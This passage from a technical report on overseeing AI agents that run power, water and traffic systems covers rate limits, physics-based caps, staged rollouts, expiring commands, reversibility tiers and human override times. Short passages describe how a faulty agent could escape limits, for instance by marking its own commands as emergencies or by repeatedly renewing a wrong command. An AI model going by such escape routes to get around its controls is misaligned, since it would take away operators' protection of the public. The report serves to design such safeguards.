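Using more meters makes a gate safer, but it also makes the gate reject more safe requests. When Xia's gate went from one meter to sixteen, the share of unsafe requests it approved under the original attack fell from 19% to 0.2%, while the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11% to 37%. Rejections rose because each extra meter is another chance for a small error to cross the limit. Cutting the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% reduced unsafe approvals and lowered false rejections by the meter check from 36% to 9%.

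Most of the safe requests that the gate rejected were very close to the limit. The meter check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator could therefore reserve the independent check for commands with little room for error. Time is a harder constraint, since reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which may be acceptable for raising a solar cap but not for preventing a train collision. Trial steps are not always possible, because a breaker, for example, cannot open halfway. They also carry some risk because they act on the real network.

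A second sensor can fail for the same reason as the first, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Taum Sauk's control system averaged the readings of two pressure sensors, but both hung in the same unsecured pipe assembly and moved together. If each of two sensors gives a false reading on one day in a thousand and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. If 5% of the faults affect both sensors, this will happen about 50 times in a million days. A third sensor on the same mounting would barely reduce that figure, because the shared faults would affect it too.

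A second AI model has the same limitation. It may notice a mistake in the first model's reasoning, but if both read the stuck sensor in the water tank, both will approve the pump. Their reasoning errors may also coincide. Xia cites a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have by chance. Two models trained on similar data might also fail together.

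How much independence an operator needs depends on what might go wrong. When the solar installations reported truthfully but the phase records were wrong, checking against a second reading from the installations led to 29% of unsafe requests being approved, compared with 28% when checking against smart meters. Under attack, the second reading led to 82% being approved, compared with 3.2% for smart meters. An operator choosing a second source should therefore trace both sources back through their sensors, mountings, communication links and records, and look for anything they share.

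## Limiting the size, speed and reach of commands

An operator will sometimes approve a wrong command, even after tracing every sensor back to its mounting. Caps on how much a command can change, how fast, and at how many places keep the harm small when that happens. Caps still work when the agent and the gate share the same false data, because they don't depend on anyone knowing whether the command is right, but the operator has to enforce them outside the agent.

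### Four separate limits

Suppose an agent in a traffic centre can retime the lights at 2,000 junctions. The operator can set four limits on the agent's commands, each of which still allows some errors that another can reduce.

| Limit | Example setting | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one change | 5 seconds of green per command | Twelve commands in a row that take a minute from one approach |
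| Rate of change | 10 seconds per approach in any 15 minutes | A 10-second cut at every junction at once |
| Commands per period | 80 an hour from the whole traffic centre | A bad plan that reaches 80 junctions before anyone sees its effect |
| Sites reached before a check | 20 junctions until staff have compared delays | A fault that appears only when many sites act together |

To limit the rate of change, the gate compares each command with the last one it released. Suppose an agent may raise a pump's output by at most 2 litres per second each minute. If it asks to go from 40 to 60 litres per second, the pump takes ten minutes to get there. That gives an operator time to notice a mistake, but it delays good commands just as much. An agent trained without the limit may see too little improvement, ask for more, and overshoot. Delay also did the most harm to Al Rafi and colleagues' simulated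 traffic controllers, so engineers should train and test an agent with its rate limits in place.

### Counting commands

A common way to limit the number of commands is the token bucket. The gate keeps a counter, the bucket, which holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute. Each time a command arrives, the gate does the following:

1. It adds *r* tokens for each minute since the last update, but never goes above *b*.
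2. If the bucket holds at least one token, it removes one and releases the command.
3. If not, it holds or refuses the command.

In any period of *T* minutes, the gate can release at most

*b* + *r* × *T*

commands. With a bucket of 20 and one new token a minute, the limit is 80 in an hour. Suppose the traffic agent malfunctions and sends 1,000 commands a minute, and staff take 20 minutes to notice. Without a limit, 20,000 commands would go out. With the bucket, at most 40 would.

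A plain count that restarts every hour is weaker, because an agent limited to 80 commands an hour could send 80 at 9.59 and another 80 at 10.00. The bucket allows a burst of 20, which is enough for an agent that has several things to fix at once, and then slows it down.

A token can also represent something other than a command, such as one megawatt. A command that switches 50 MW then uses 50 tokens, so the agent can't get around the limit by putting more equipment into each command. Agents that act on the same network should share a bucket, because ten agents with separate buckets could together do ten times as much. The gate should check a held command again before releasing it, as it would after a slow human approval.

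Great Britain's smart-meter system already limits the number of commands, although its designers had conventional software in mind. Energy companies send commands to meters through a central network run by the Data Communications Company (DCC). Under SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, part of the code that governs the system, companies set a threshold for the number of commands of a given type over a period of between one minute and 30 days. If a company sets no threshold for a critical command, such as one that disconnects a home, the DCC sets it to zero a day. SECCo explains elsewhere that the DCC's central systems hold any commands over the threshold unless the company reviews them and asks for their release.

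The default of zero is worth copying for AI agents, because it blocks any critical command that nobody planned for. The rest of the scheme works only if the thresholds are set sensibly. If a proposed threshold doesn't fit its guidance, the DCC telephones a senior officer at the company, but applies the threshold if the officer confirms it. The thresholds also don't restrict what commands within the limit do, so a supplier allowed 500 disconnections a day could send all 500 to the wrong homes.

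### Trying a command at a few sites first

In a staged rollout, a command goes to a few sites, and staff or software check the results before it goes to more. The traffic agent's new plan might run at 20 junctions for an hour, then at 200, then at all 2,000. If staff stop a bad plan after the first stage, it will have delayed about a hundredth as many drivers as it would have in an hour at all 2,000.

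The operator should write the stop rule before the rollout starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For example, the system might restore the old plan if the average delay at the 20 junctions is more than half a minute longer than at 20 similar junctions, or if the measurements stop arriving.

Such a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer because traffic varies. Suppose delay at each junction varies independently, with a standard deviation of one minute. With 20 junctions in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32 minutes. The rule would catch a plan that adds a minute about 94% of the time, and would stop a harmless plan about 6% of the time. A first stage with only five junctions in each group would limit the damage from a bad plan, but the rule would catch that plan only 79% of the time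 and would stop a harmless one 21% of the time.

Each stage also has to run long enough, and at the right time of day, for any harm to appear. A stage that runs only for an hour at 3 a.m., for example, would show almost nothing about a plan for the morning peak.

Some faults don't show up in early stages. If an agent starts one car charger at 10 p.m., the effect on the national grid is too small to measure, and the same is probably true of a thousand. The command would pass the stop rule at every small stage and cause trouble only at the last one. Engineers need to calculate the limit for commands like this in advance.

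### Calculating limits from physics

Large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe. When demand suddenly exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the machines' rotation, so they slow down. The energy stored in that rotation is the grid's inertia. At normal frequency it equals *H* × *S*, where *S* is the combined rating of the machines and *H* is how many seconds the stored energy alone could sustain output at that rating.

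The energy in a spinning machine rises with the square of its speed, so at frequency *f* the store holds

*E* = *H* × *S* × (*f* ÷ *f*₀)²

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency. Close to *f*₀, a small change in frequency changes *E* by 2 × *H* × *S* ÷ *f*₀ for each hertz. If demand exceeds generation by Δ*P*, the store loses energy at that rate, and the frequency initially falls by

Δ*P* × *f*₀ ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

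hertz per second.

If an agent switches on 200,000 car chargers of 7 kW each at the same instant, demand rises by 1,400 MW. On a 50 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds and *S* = 30,000 MVA, frequency starts to fall at 1,400 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.29 Hz per second. It would drop by half a hertz in less than two seconds if nothing responded. In practice, batteries and power stations start to respond within seconds, so the formula describes only the beginning of the fall. But a fast change in frequency leaves them little time and can trigger emergency disconnection of customers, as Frontier Economics' *Evolution of the GB inertia market* points out. If the same chargers start gradually over ten minutes, demand rises by only 2.3 MW per second, which gives power stations time to follow.

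Engineers can rearrange the formula to find a cap. If the agent must never move the frequency faster than 0.1 Hz per second, the largest sudden change it can make is 2 × 4 × 30,000 × 0.1 ÷ 50 = 480 MW, or about 68,600 chargers. The actual cap should be lower, because a power station might fail at the same moment.

The cap also has to change with the grid. The grid in this example stores 120 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), the unit Ofgem (2025), Britain's energy regulator, uses for inertia. That is the minimum that NESO, Britain's grid operator, has required. NESO has proposed lowering it to 102 GVA·s, arguing that this would not materially increase the remaining risk. According to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)*, NESO sent Ofgem further evidence in March 2026 and was awaiting a decision. At 102 GVA·s, the 200,000 chargers would cause an initial fall of 0.34 Hz per second,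 and the cap would shrink from 480 MW to 408 MW. An operator who had typed the old cap into an agent's permissions would have to remember to change it.

Water pipes have a similar limit, because a moving column of water is heavy. When a valve closes, the water next to it stops first and a pressure wave travels back up the pipe. If the valve closes quickly, the pressure rises by

Δ*p* = *ρ* × *a* × Δ*v*

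where *ρ* is the density of water, *a* the speed of the wave and Δ*v* the reduction in flow speed. With a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, stopping a flow of 1 metre per second adds 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or about 12 bar. That is the pressure under roughly 120 metres of water, and it comes on top of the normal pressure in the pipe.

"Quickly" here means before the wave has travelled to the far end and back. In a pipe of length *L* = 3 km, that takes 2 × 3,000 ÷ 1,200 = 5 seconds. If the closure takes a longer time *t*, the returning wave relieves some of the pressure, and the rise is roughly

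Δ*p* ≈ 2 × *ρ* × *L* × Δ*v* ÷ *t*

A 50-second closure therefore adds about 1.2 bar if the flow falls steadily. But many valves cut off most of the flow in the last part of their travel, so limiting how fast the valve turns may not be enough.

One limit is rarely enough on its own. In the same pipe, an agent that may reduce the flow by only 0.1 metres per second at a time adds about 1.2 bar with each command, however fast the valve moves. If it sends ten such commands within 5 seconds, the waves add up to 12 bar again. The cap on size protects the pipe only if another limit keeps the commands far enough apart for each wave to die away.

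### Random delays for car chargers

British law includes a limit of this kind. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charge point to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. The charge point generates a new delay each time, to the nearest second. If the delays are spread evenly, about 333 of the 200,000 chargers start each second, which gives the 2.3 MW per second calculated above.

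Another part of the same regulations makes the delay more necessary. New charge points come with default charging hours outside the peak, which ends at 10 p.m. on weekdays. The default moves demand out of the peak, but it can also lead many chargers to start at the same moment, when the peak ends. Owners can change the hours and can cancel the delay any time it applies.

A random delay is a particularly robust limit because it works without communication between the chargers, and even if the program that schedules them sends bad commands. If an agent mistakenly tells every car to charge now, demand rises over ten minutes instead of all at once. It still rises by the full 1,400 MW, so the delay only gives someone time to respond.

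The regulations also require that a company be able to change the maximum delay remotely, and each charge point must be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds. Remote adjustment is useful if the grid becomes more fragile, but a remote command could also weaken the protection. An agent that schedules charging should not have permission to change the delay.

The number of appliances under remote control is about to grow. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the British government's aim of 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030. Switching on 10 GW at once in the example grid would make frequency fall at about 2.1 Hz per second. Draft rules for other smart appliances would incorporate the charge-point rules and set requirements for grid stability, according to CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*.

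### Separate controllers that act as one

Sites can act together without anyone sending a command to all of them. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia left the grid almost at once, although no grid company had disconnected it. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the loss to the data centres' own protective controls, which were conventional automation with no learned model.

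The event began when a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230 kV line. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so local voltage dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked correctly every time.

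Data centres switch to batteries during a voltage dip, and many switch back as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also counted the dips, and typically, after three in one minute, the site moved to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

Each data centre's rule was reasonable for its owner, since repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come. The sites acted together because many had similar rules and all saw the same dips. A cap on the size of each action would not have helped much, because each battery system in a typical centralised design handles only 2 to 5 MW. Nobody had bad data, unlike in the accidents at Fort Totten and Taum Sauk.

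The consequences were mild, partly because the eastern North American grid is huge. The drop in demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off equipment that was holding it up. On the much smaller grid in the charger example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would have raised the frequency by about 0.31 Hz per second.

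According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop 2,970 MW of load. The sudden loss raised the voltage, which caused other data centres to drop another 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two drops combined. The second group responded to a disturbance that the first had caused, so separate controllers can reinforce one another even without similar settings.

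AI agents could synchronize in both ways. If ten companies use the same model to schedule batteries, and every copy reads the same price forecast, they may all start charging in the same minute. Different models might do so too if the forecast is striking enough. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. One remedy is to divide the physical cap equally among the agents, so that each of the ten may switch at most 48 MW of the 480 MW at once. This wastes capacity when only one company needs to act, but it works even if competitors share no information. A shared token bucket wastes less capacity, but it needs someone to run it and a reliable link to every agent.

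Grid authorities first need to know which controllers might act together. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) asks, but does not require, grid planners to collect data centres' trip settings and maximum ramp rates (how fast their demand can rise or fall), and to identify faults that could make many sites drop off the grid together.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would go further by banning large data centres from disconnecting solely because they had counted a certain number of dips. A site whose equipment can't meet that requirement would have to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, just enough to have covered the 2024 event. PJM and NERC submitted separate proposals to the federal regulator in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).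 PJM planned to work out ramp-rate limits in early 2027, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

### When an emergency needs fast action

A limit can sometimes prevent an action that the network needs. If a 1,400 MW power station fails, frequency in the example grid falls at 0.29 Hz per second, and switching off 200,000 chargers immediately would restore the balance. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, only about 23 MW would have switched off after ten seconds. Presumably for this reason, the British regulations suspend the delay while a charge point is providing "response" services to the grid.

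If an agent can exempt its own command from the limit by marking it as an emergency, a faulty agent can escape the limit whenever it wrongly judges that there is one. It would be safer for each charger to measure the frequency at its own connection, stop charging immediately when the frequency is low, and otherwise apply the delay, whatever the agent requests. Engineers could set different chargers to respond at different frequencies, say from 49.8 Hz down to 49.5 Hz. A small shortfall would then switch off a few chargers and a large one would switch off most, making the response less likely to overshoot.

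A slower return of demand after a disturbance is not always safer. PJM's draft would have a data centre return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering from a short dip, because the power stations that supplied it are still running. After the 2024 event, when the load had been off the grid for hours, NERC recommended reconnecting at agreed ramp rates. A single limit on how fast demand may rise could not satisfy both.

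Limits that come from physics should stay in place during an emergency. Suppose a main bursts and is leaking 100 litres a second when an agent starts to close the valve. If the flow falls steadily to zero, a 50-second closure loses 2,500 litres and a 5-second closure loses 250. The faster closure would save 2,250 litres but risk a 12-bar surge that could burst the pipe somewhere else.

Limits that are merely cautious can be more flexible. For example, a separate token bucket for a short list of emergency commands would stop routine commands from using up the allowance for emergencies. People can also raise a limit temporarily, but they need a quick way to do it. The DCC may take up to 72 hours to process a change to a smart-meter threshold, or up to 24 hours if the company requesting it justifies the urgency.

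That could be a problem after a cyberattack, when companies may have a backlog of commands larger than their thresholds allow. SECCo's *Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident* (2024) proposed letting the DCC raise the thresholds for a limited time, with approval from a security committee, and then restore the original values. The DCC told a member of the working group that it would restore the original values only once the backlog had cleared, and that the timing would be a judgement call. For an AI agent, it would be safer to have the higher limit lapse at a fixed time unless someone renews it, because people busy with an emergency may forget they raised it.

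## Which actions can be undone, and how quickly

Limits on size and speed keep a mistake small, but the harm also depends on how long the mistake takes to undo, which is usually much longer than cancelling the command takes. If an agent sets a dosing pump to ten times the right amount of chlorine, an operator can correct the setting in seconds. But the operator can't take back water that people have already drunk, and the water still in the main has too much chlorine. A main 5 km long and 60 cm across holds about 1,400 cubic metres, which takes almost four hours to clear at 100 litres a second.

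Software agents have the same limitation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's working memory can always be restored to an earlier state, but its changes to the outside world can only partly be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent.

### Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019

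A power cut on 9 August 2019 shows how much recovery times can differ after a single event. The equipment involved was all conventional automation, with no learned model. At 4.52 p.m. lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line returned to normal after about 20 seconds, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that then operated the grid. But at almost the same moment a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output, and many small generators disconnected themselves, removing about 1,500 MW of supply in total.

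ESO was holding 1,022 MW of fast reserve, enough for the 1,000 MW loss it had to plan for. The reserve stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, but it was already in use when the power station lost another 210 MW. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays disconnected about 1.15 million customers to protect the rest of the grid. Frequency was back at 50 Hz within 5 minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power within 45 minutes, according to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

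The railway took much longer to recover. Frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds, but the drop shut down 29 trains of two related types, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Drivers restarted seven with a battery reset. The other 22 each needed a technician with a laptop, and some were hard to reach. Train companies cancelled 371 services and part of another 220. The Office of Rail and Road says full service returned within 24 hours, but the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) describes major delays that lasted into Sunday, two days after the power cut.

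The 22 trains were running newer software, which Siemens, the manufacturer, had designed to be safer. With the older version, a driver who didn't know why a train had shut down could reset it and send power back into a damaged component. Siemens therefore prevented drivers from resetting some shutdowns until a technician had found the cause. These included shutdowns caused by low supply frequency, although the trains could safely have restarted once the frequency recovered. Siemens later accepted that including them was a mistake.

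Most faults on the list affect one train at a time, so waiting for a technician is tolerable, but low frequency affects every train at once. The train operator initially sent 18 technicians. If each restart took an hour, including travel, they could restart 18 trains in an hour but would need two hours for 22. An agent that disabled 200 signal cabinets, each needing a visit, would cause the same kind of technician shortage.

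### Recovery times compared

The times below begin when someone corrects the command or clears the original fault, except where the table says otherwise.

| Action or event | Time to recover | What recovery needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong speed-limit sign | 30 seconds, until the next setting | A working link and a correct new setting | Decision interval on Interstate 24 |
| A bad signal plan that ran for half an hour | 30 minutes | Spare capacity to clear the queue | Illustrative |
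| A train held for ten minutes | Up to an hour | Slack in the timetable | Illustrative |
| Displaced crews and trains | One to two days | Technicians, crews and a revised timetable | Office of Rail and Road; E3C |
| An opened breaker on a sound line | About 20 seconds | Automatic reclosing | ESO, for the line that lightning struck |
| 1.15 million disconnected customers | Up to 45 minutes from the lightning strike | Spare generation and coordinated reconnection | Ofgem |
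| A regional blackout | Hours to days | Power stations that can start without outside power | Illustrative |
| A wrong chemical dose in a water main | About four hours | Clean water and somewhere to discharge the bad water | Illustrative, from the main described above |
| An overtopped reservoir that breaches, as at Taum Sauk | Years | Rebuilding | Illustrative |

These are the times needed to restore service. Some losses remain afterwards, such as a flight that a passenger missed because the trains weren't running.

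### What makes an action recoverable

An action is recoverable if the operator can still reach a safe state from every likely outcome, using the controls that remain. To turn this into a test, an operator has to choose a deadline *T* and a required probability *δ*, and then check that

Pr(safe state within *T*, using only the remaining controls) ≥ *δ*

For example, an agent might open a breaker that it can reclose remotely within a minute in 97% of cases. In 2% of cases the communication link fails and a crew takes two hours to reach the breaker, and in 1% the mechanism jams and the repair takes a day. The probability of undoing the action within two hours is therefore 99%. But if a hospital on that line has batteries that last 30 minutes, the probability of restoring power before they run out is only 97%.

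The idea that a machine should be able to undo its actions comes from research on safe exploration, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error without destroying themselves. Earlier methods generally assumed that a learner could get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that this is false for most physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter can't take off again. They defined a way of exploring as *δ*-safe if, whenever someone stops it, a return plan can bring the system back to its starting state with probability at least *δ*.

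They also showed why some simpler definitions fail. A list of safe states is not enough, because the same state may be harmless on one visit and dangerous after many. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough either. For example, an operator may know that once a breaker is open, one of two switching sequences will restore power and the other will damage a transformer, but not know which is which. Opening the breaker is then unsafe, because a way back exists but no single plan is reliable.

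Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires a return to the starting state but sets no deadline, so a repair that takes a year counts as much as one that takes a second. On a road network where the traffic has changed, returning to the starting state may no longer be possible or desirable. Infrastructure operators therefore need a deadline and a wider choice of safe states.

In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to learn from its own experience which changes are irreversible. A model predicts which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to predict, as with a whole glass and a broken one, the change is probably hard to reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility over a fixed period, which misses changes that take longer to reverse, and for applying one threshold everywhere. It instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility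 for each action in each state, and adds an explicit rollback step. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent estimates how likely each state is to be reversible. It values an irreversible state as if every later reward would be lower than the worst normal reward, so it learns to avoid such states.

An agent can't safely collect examples of irreversible mistakes on a live grid, so these methods would have to rely on a simulator or past incidents. *POLAR* (2026), a safeguard for software agents, may be easier to adapt. It plans the recovery steps in order before the agent acts and shows them to whoever approves the action. A grid agent could submit a similar undo plan with each command, and the safety gate could simulate both.

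### Commands that expire

Equipment under an expiring command returns to a preset default unless the command is renewed, so a mistake can end even when the operator has lost contact with the equipment. Australian electricity networks control rooftop solar this way, using conventional software rather than a learned model.

Networks used to set a permanent limit on how much power each home could export, low enough for the worst spring day. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes a trial of limits that vary between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase. In South Australia, devices could export at 10 kW or their full capacity 99.4% of the time. SA Power Networks' *CSIP-AUS Connect* (2025) reports that 27,000 customers there had approval for flexible exports by October 2025. A home that loses its internet connection drops to the lower limit, which is zero in some rural areas (SA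 Power Networks, *Solar Flexible Exports*).

The messages follow IEEE 2030.5, an international standard for communication between electricity companies and customers' equipment. Each command covers a set period, and a default control applies when no command is active. Equipment normally checks for new commands every five minutes. If it loses contact with the company's server, the DER Integration API Technical Working Group's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) requires it to:

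1. carry out the commands it has already stored;
2. move gradually to the default limit;
3. keep trying to reconnect, and fetch the latest schedule when it succeeds.

At the usual rate, a 10 kW system takes about five minutes to go from 10 kW down to 1.5 kW.

Stored commands prevent a brief internet fault from cutting exports, but they can prolong a mistake. Equipment must be able to store at least 24 commands. A bad schedule could run for two hours after the link fails if each command covers five minutes, or twelve hours if each covers half an hour. The working group advises companies to taper later commands towards the default, because conditions may change while the equipment is out of reach.

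Expiry also doesn't stop a faulty agent from repeatedly renewing its own wrong command, so renewal should depend on a check outside the agent, such as a fresh simulation or an independent measurement.

The return to the default has to be gradual because many homes may lose contact together. If all 27,000 customers were exporting 10 kW and dropped to 1.5 kW at once, the grid would lose about 230 MW. The working group forbids immediate reversion for this reason, but a system that Energy Queensland tested in its laboratory reverted immediately. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) also reports that exports fell to zero when the inverter lost its local gateway, although the agreement entitled the customer to export at least 1.5 kW.

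Results in the field were worse. In August 2024, Energy Queensland used smart meters to check three ways of lowering export limits. One was to cancel the normal commands so that sites would fall back to their fixed limits. Among flexible sites in contact with the server, 43% exported more than they should have. This figure combines the three tests, so it doesn't show how often the fallback failed, but an operator can't assume that installed equipment follows the standard.

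Product tests now cover lost communication and ramp rates. In New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, installers must also test each site, according to the *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025) from Ausgrid, Endeavour Energy, Essential Energy and Evoenergy. In this test, the server sets a default limit of 1.5 kW, checks that the site stays within it, and then sends a command for zero exports. The link stays up throughout and the ramp rate is set to 100%, so the test shows that a site can stay within its default limit, but not that it will move to that limit gradually after losing contact.

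### Confirming a change before it becomes permanent

A solar inverter can fall back to a single number, but a road junction needs a complete timing plan, and often the best one available is the plan that was running before. Commit-then-confirm restores it automatically. Network engineers use this method when they reconfigure a distant router and might cut off their own access. At a junction, it would work as follows:

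1. The roadside controller saves the current plan and reports that it has done so.
2. It switches to the agent's plan and starts a timer.
3. If a separate check of the traffic confirms the new plan in time, the controller keeps it.
4. If no confirmation arrives, the controller restores the old plan.

The timer has to be in the roadside cabinet so that it works when the agent or the link fails. Its length depends on how quickly harm builds up. If a bad plan lets through only 800 of the 1,000 vehicles that arrive each hour, the queue fills a 300-metre street in about 13 minutes. A ten-minute timer would restore the old plan before then, with 33 vehicles waiting. With a two-minute timer, only about seven would be waiting, perhaps too few for the check to distinguish a bad plan from ordinary variation.

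Recovery needs spare capacity. If 1,000 vehicles arrive each hour and the old traffic plan can pass 1,200, a queue of 33 vehicles clears in ten minutes. If the plan can pass only 1,050, the queue takes 40 minutes to clear, and if it can pass only 1,000, the queue remains until fewer vehicles arrive. The operator should therefore check how much capacity is spare before letting an agent experiment, and suspend the experiment when something else uses up that capacity.

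The 2019 power cut shows why that second check is necessary. Britain's grid could recover from losing 1,000 MW at 4.52 p.m., but not from losing another 210 MW a minute later, because the reserve was already in use. The reserve also provided less than planned. ESO could check the performance of most of its fastest reserve, and about 11% of that had not delivered as expected.

### Setting approval by recovery time and reach

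*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes, from those with no effect to those that are irreversible. An agent may take a fully restorable action first and notify someone afterward. An action is fully restorable only if the agent has a record of the earlier state and can restore it without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Most infrastructure commands fail the last condition. For example, drivers react to a traffic signal as soon as it changes.

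Requiring a person to approve every change to a physical state is sensible for a general-purpose assistant but unworkable for many control systems. On Interstate 24, 67 gantries that each choose a speed limit every 30 seconds would generate 8,040 approval requests an hour.

An operator could instead use measured recovery times. The thresholds here are invented, and each operator would have to set its own.

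| Time to reach a safe state | Up to 10,000 people affected | More than 10,000 people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | Agent acts alone | One operator approves |
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | One operator approves | Two people approve |
| Over 1 hour, up to 1 day | Two people approve | Agent only advises |
| Over 1 day, or likely serious injury | Agent only advises | Agent only advises |

The time runs from the command until 99% of outcomes have reached a safe state, including the time to notice a problem. For the breaker described earlier, that is two hours if operators notice immediately that it has opened, so two people must approve the action even if the breaker serves only 300 homes. If engineers add a backup communication link that always works when the first one fails, 99% of outcomes reach a safe state within a minute and the agent may act alone. Engineers therefore have an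 incentive to make actions easier to undo.

Automatic rollback can also reduce the number of approvals a traffic signal plan needs. Without it, a bad plan at 20 junctions might run for 30 minutes and leave queues that take another 30 to clear. At 1,000 vehicles an hour per junction and one person per vehicle, it would affect 20,000 people, so two people would have to approve the plan. If a timer rolled the plan back after ten minutes and the queues cleared in another ten, it would affect about 6,700 people, and one operator's approval would be enough.

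Operators should apply the rule to a whole series of commands if an agent could send them before anyone noticed a fault. One wrong speed limit lasts 30 seconds, but a faulty agent may post another immediately afterwards.

Measuring recovery times in drills is better than guessing them from the name of an action. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings with AI help, only 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter.

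Waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. In 2019, Britain's grid had only seconds to disconnect 1.15 million customers, who lost power for up to 45 minutes. Under this rule, that action would require two approvals. Britain instead uses relays with fixed settings to disconnect customers automatically, so the action doesn't depend on an agent or an approval queue.

### When undoing makes things worse

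Restoring an earlier state can erase changes made after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent edit a file, adding a later edit by someone else, and then restoring the original. In all eight cases, the restoration erased the later edit. A program that first checked for later changes did not restore the file, which preserved the later edit.

On a power network, automatically rolling back a command could kill someone. Suppose an agent moves customers off a feeder, and an hour later a repair crew starts work on the dead line. If the agent's command is then rolled back, the line becomes live again while the crew is touching it. Physical locks and earthing should prevent this, but the rollback program should also check whether anything has changed since it saved the old state. Australia's solar rules include a similar precaution. After a power cut, equipment must delete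 its stored commands, return to its default settings and request new commands.

Undoing an action can also cause a second disruption. After the 2019 power cut, two networks owned by UK Power Networks began reconnecting customers before ESO told them to. According to ESO, one had finished by 4.56 p.m., two minutes before ESO allowed any network to start. The early reconnection did no harm that day but could have jeopardised the recovery, according to Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*. UK Power Networks paid £1.5 million for reconnecting customers early.

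The danger would have been greater if every network had done the same. ESO puts the disconnected demand at 931 MW and the grid's inertia before the event at 210 GVA·s. Reconnecting everyone at once would have made frequency fall at about 931 × 50 ÷ (2 × 210,000), or 0.11 Hz per second. Some small generators disconnected automatically at 0.125 Hz per second, so a grid with slightly less inertia might have lost them again. ESO instead told the networks to restore demand gradually.

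An automatic reversal may also repeat the original fault if nobody has found the cause. Siemens stopped drivers from resetting some trains for this reason. In Virginia in 2024, equipment kept reconnecting a line with a permanent fault, and the repeated voltage dips led data centres to disconnect from the grid. Automatic reversal should therefore stop after a set number of attempts, and a person should then look for the cause.

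A safety gate should treat each reversal as a new command and simulate it from the network's current state. If going back is no longer safe, the operator must move the network to another state that is safe. For the feeder under repair, that means keeping the customers on the line that now supplies them and reducing that line's load.

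## Whether people can take over in time

Someone has to notice that an agent has gone wrong before anyone can move the network to a safer state. A human override is a person's power to veto, interrupt or replace the agent's action. It prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

A legal duty to keep a person in charge doesn't shorten any of these times.

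### Veto, interruption and takeover

With a veto, the agent announces a command and the system sends it after a set delay unless someone objects. If the operator must approve the command instead, the system holds it until they do. An overloaded operator therefore lets bad commands through under a veto system and delays good ones under an approval system.

An operator who interrupts a command stops it while it is taking effect. The operator has from when the equipment begins to respond, which may be long before an alarm sounds, until the harm becomes serious.

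In a takeover, a person replaces the agent and runs the equipment. The time for a takeover starts when the agent stops or loses control. Acting takes longer than pressing a stop button, because the person has to keep the system stable by hand.

The times below are invented, except that the relay and the traffic queue come from earlier examples.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act | Total | Time to harm |
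|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit that needs a protective trip | 5 s | 20 s | 5 s | 5 s | 35 s | Under 1 s |
| Voltage rise on a solar feeder | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min | 5 min | 9 min | 8 min |
| Traffic queue from a bad signal plan | 5 min | 2 min | 1 min | 2 min | 10 min | 13 min |
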